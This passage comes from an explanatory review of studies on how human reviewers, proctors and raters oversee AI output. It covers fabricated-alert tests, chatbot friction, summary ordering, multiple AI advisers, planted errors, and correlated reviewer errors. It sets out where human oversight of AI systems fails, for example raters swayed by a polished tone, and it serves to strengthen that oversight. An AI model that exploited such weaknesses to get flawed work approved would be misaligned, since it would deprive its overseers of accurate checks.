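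Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested whether proctors reject false alerts. The researchers, who work at Duolingo, attached fabricated alerts to 170 sessions that had already passed review, and mixed these into the proctors' normal work without telling them. The proctors rejected only half of the fabricated alerts. Ortmann Lee adds in the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) that the proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy checks, which had evidently not exposed the problem.

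Duolingo then rewrote the guidelines. The old ones listed irregular typing as supporting evidence, although the detector had already based its alert on typing. Duolingo removed typing from the list, added the visible presence of an outside source, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. About five months after the first round, the researchers repeated the test with 170 other sessions.

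| Alerts that proctors rejected | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, all test takers | 50% | 71% |
| Fabricated, Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| Fabricated, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| Fabricated, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine | 9% | 13% |

The nationality groups are small, at 15 to 30 people per round, and only the rise for Chinese test takers was statistically significant. Still, the 18% in the first round is alarming because it means proctors upheld about four in five baseless accusations against Chinese test takers.

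Proctors may have been right to reject more "genuine" alerts under the new guidelines, although Belzak and colleagues describe the rise from 9% to 13% as a trade-off. A genuine alert is one that the detector really produced, and some of those are false alarms. Suppose that 18% were false alarms, that proctors rejected these as often as the fabricated alerts, and that they upheld every accurate alert. They would then have rejected 9% of genuine alerts under the old guidelines and 12.8% under the new ones, almost exactly what happened. But the same figures could also mean that proctors let more cheats through. Nobody knows which of the flagged people had cheated, so the study can't show whether the new guidelines made proctors better at telling accurate alerts from false ones or only more sceptical.

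Belzak and colleagues also didn't randomly assign proctors to the guidelines. The sessions differed, the test's appearance had changed, and other changes over those months may explain part of the improvement. The remedy took little work, though, since Duolingo changed neither the detector nor the interface.

### Friction in the chat window

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six chatbots that were deliberately harder to use. Twenty-four people wrote short paragraphs on general topics with each of the six, with an ordinary chatbot, and without AI. They rated how strongly they felt that each text was their own, on a scale from 1 to 5. Texts written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.00.

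| What the chatbot required | Rise in ownership over the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|
| Answer the chatbot's questions, because it gave no answers | +2.25 |
| Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | +1.92 |
| Build up an answer from replies of one sentence each | +1.38 |
| Slide a timer to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time | +1.21 |
| Draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | +1.04 |
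| Hold down four keys to keep the reply visible | +1.00 |

Every design increased people's workload and took longer, on average, than writing without AI. The chatbot that only asked questions also had the largest effect on memory. Later in the session, people recalled about 78% of what they had written with it, against 38% with the ordinary chatbot and 88% when they had written alone.

Of the six, drafting an answer first is the closest to cognitive forcing, and it was the only one that did not significantly improve recall. After people wrote their draft, the chatbot gave them finished prose they could adopt. Chen and Gero suggest that an initial contribution may not be enough to keep someone involved.

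People also worked around the friction. One padded a request with repeated letters to reach the required length, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Hiding the reply led some people to ask for shorter answers and others to give up on the AI. One participant found repeatedly losing access so distracting that they had less attention for the writing.

The study shows that friction can make people do more of the work, but it doesn't show that they become better judges. The topics required no research, and Chen and Gero did not measure whether anyone caught an error. A stronger sense of ownership could lead a person to check a text more carefully or to defend its mistakes.

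Changing the order in which people see information would be less annoying. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The summaries influenced people's opinions more when shown before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so they were not good judges of what had influenced them.

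This is a reason for a rater checking a summary to read the source first, though doing so takes up the time that the summary was meant to save. The experiment measured opinions of things like cameras and dog leashes. Those opinions have no correct answer, so the experiment shows how to reduce a summary's influence but not whether accuracy would improve.

### Several AI voices

One confident answer may discourage people from thinking, so an interface could show several views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes displaying a few AI personas side by side, such as a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher. The user would compare their views instead of receiving a finished answer. The paper draws on multiplayer games, in which each role sees only part of the situation, and suggests limiting the number of personas to what users can hold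 in working memory. It is a literature review with a mock-up and includes no user tests.

One weakness is that the same model would typically play every persona. If the model has learned something false, the Fact Checker may repeat it. The paper also cites an experiment in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, and acknowledges that an unbalanced set of personas could increase the pressure to conform.

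*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested advice from several AIs. These were simple prediction programs with explanations written by GPT-4o, not personas with different outlooks. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They recorded their own prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

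Accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Three AIs also raised median accuracy on the dating task from about 64% to 68%, but accuracy on the reoffending task did not improve significantly. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

With three advisers, a single dissenter made a large difference to how people treated the majority.

| Task | Kept their own right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / one dissenter | Switched to the majority's right answer: unanimous / one dissenter |
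|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

With a dissenter, people seemed more independent (first column of percentages), but they also became less willing to accept good advice (second column). When they had initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was no better with a dissenter on any task, and on income it was slightly worse (51% against 57%). The dissenter seems to have made people more sceptical without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the AIs disagreed more often on hard cases, where the majority was less reliable.

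The result also shows that having people answer before they see advice has limits. Every participant made a prediction first, but on the income task they still gave up a right answer about four times in five when three AIs agreed on the wrong one.

### The rating task

Developers can also split a rater's judgment into separate questions. Lee gives an example from exam monitoring, in which software reports headphones and a reviewer decides whether to flag the session. If the object is a hearing aid, the reviewer will say no, to avoid penalising the test taker. The company may then record a detection error, although the software correctly spotted something that looks like headphones. Lee would ask separately whether the detection is correct and whether it warrants a violation. A rater could likewise judge whether a chatbot's answer is correct and, separately, whether it is well written, in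 line with Coyne's advice to split the task into dimensions.

Lee reports no trial of the split form. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked each type of error separately, but tone still seemed to affect their judgements of factual errors, so separate boxes don't guarantee independent judgements. They do let a developer see when a rater likes an answer but thinks it is wrong, which a single vote doesn't show.

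Rewriting every answer in the same neutral style would remove distracting differences in style before the rater sees them. So far researchers have mainly used restyling to expose biases in AI judges, not to help human raters. Rewriting can change the substance, as it apparently did for a few of the restyled research ideas, and dropping a hedge can make a cautious claim false. Developers also can't learn which style users prefer from ratings of neutral text, so someone would have to rate the original answers as well.

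Expert raters know more, but they can still be influenced. Chen and Gero cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which suggestions from a language model made expert annotators work more than twice as fast. The suggestions also shifted the experts' decisions towards the model's and led them to overlook several rare but important concepts. Experts are also expensive. Some AI companies pay lawyers $400 an hour, and at that rate a 15-minute check costs $100.

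The evidence for source checking is stronger. In the Google DeepMind experiment, showing raters quotations without the AI's verdict improved their accuracy without making them worse at catching the AI's errors, although the benefit faded with practice. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Quoting the relevant clause of a 90-page contract is therefore likely to help more than linking to the whole document.

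Repeating items, as in the three-day test with ChatGPT users, shows whether a rater gives the same verdict twice, but a rater who always prefers the polished answer would pass. Developers could learn more by repeating the same claims in a different style. They would need many such pairs for each rater, because people also change their minds for other reasons.

Developers can also record what people do after they approve an AI's output. Lee describes a user who accepts an AI's suggestion and then rewrites or deletes it. If the log ends when the user accepts, the company counts the suggestion as a success and may train on it. Comparing what the AI proposed with what the user kept would show what the user corrected, but not the faults the user missed.

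### Planted errors

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are paying attention can plant errors in their work, as Duolingo did. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 60%. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 21 percentage points. The reviewer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%. (A method better suited to small samples gives 39% to 78%.) A colleague who catches 15 of 20 may be no better. If the reviewer caught 120 of 200, the range would narrow to 53% to 67%, but at two planted errors a day, collecting 200 results would take 100 working days. Pooling results gives a faster answer about a whole team.

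The detection rate also has to be compared with the rate at which reviewers reject sound work. A reviewer who rejects 12 of 20 planted errors is distinguishing errors from sound work well if they also reject only 2 of 20 sound outputs, but hardly at all if they reject 11.

Planted errors must resemble the ones that reviewers actually face. A misspelt name in a polished report tests something different from a false claim that the AI has argued well. Frequent planting can also distort the measurement, because people who expect an error every hour may look harder than usual. The organisation must also make sure that planted errors do no damage. Duolingo used sessions whose test takers already had certified scores, so nobody could lose a university place through a proctor's mistake.

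Measuring vigilance doesn't necessarily improve it. Duolingo's study used the planted alerts to compare two sets of guidelines and did not test whether planting them made proctors more careful. Quick feedback on missed errors might help, as it may have in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### Rotation, practice and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention, and help them maintain their skill in the underlying work, but their position paper does not test these measures. Rotation would make sense if attention declines during a session, as the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers suggests. But a fresh reviewer doesn't know what an agent has already done, so the organisation would need to allow time for a proper handover.

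Bainbridge argues that people keep their skills by using them, which is a reason for reviewers to work regularly without AI. The organisation would lose some of the speed it bought the AI for. To find out whether the practice helps, it would have to test reviewers on planted errors before and after. Advanced programmers got better results, which shows that skill is valuable but not how many hours of unaided work would preserve it.

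Separating roles means that the person who builds or uses a system doesn't approve it. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but Ghanem explains why two separate parties can still miss the same flaws. If b is the chance that the builder makes an error on a task and t is the chance that the reviewer misses it, then across all tasks

chance that an error escapes = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

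The covariance is positive when the reviewer misses a larger share of errors on the tasks where the builder makes more of them. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder makes errors on 10% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, and the reviewer misses 20% of the errors on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. Multiplying the averages, 30% and 40%, gives an estimate that errors will escape on 12% of tasks. The true figure is 16%, because most errors occur on the hard tasks, where the reviewer misses more of them.

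Hiring an outside firm doesn't remove the extra 4 points if its staff find the same tasks hard. Ghanem argues that shared AI tools make the problem worse, since two independent companies that rely on the same model may miss the same errors. Even models from different vendors learn from much of the same public text and code. Ghanem therefore recommends adding checks that work differently, such as formal proofs or software that tests a program against fixed rules. A confident tone doesn't affect these checks, but they cover only the kinds of error that someone specified in advance.
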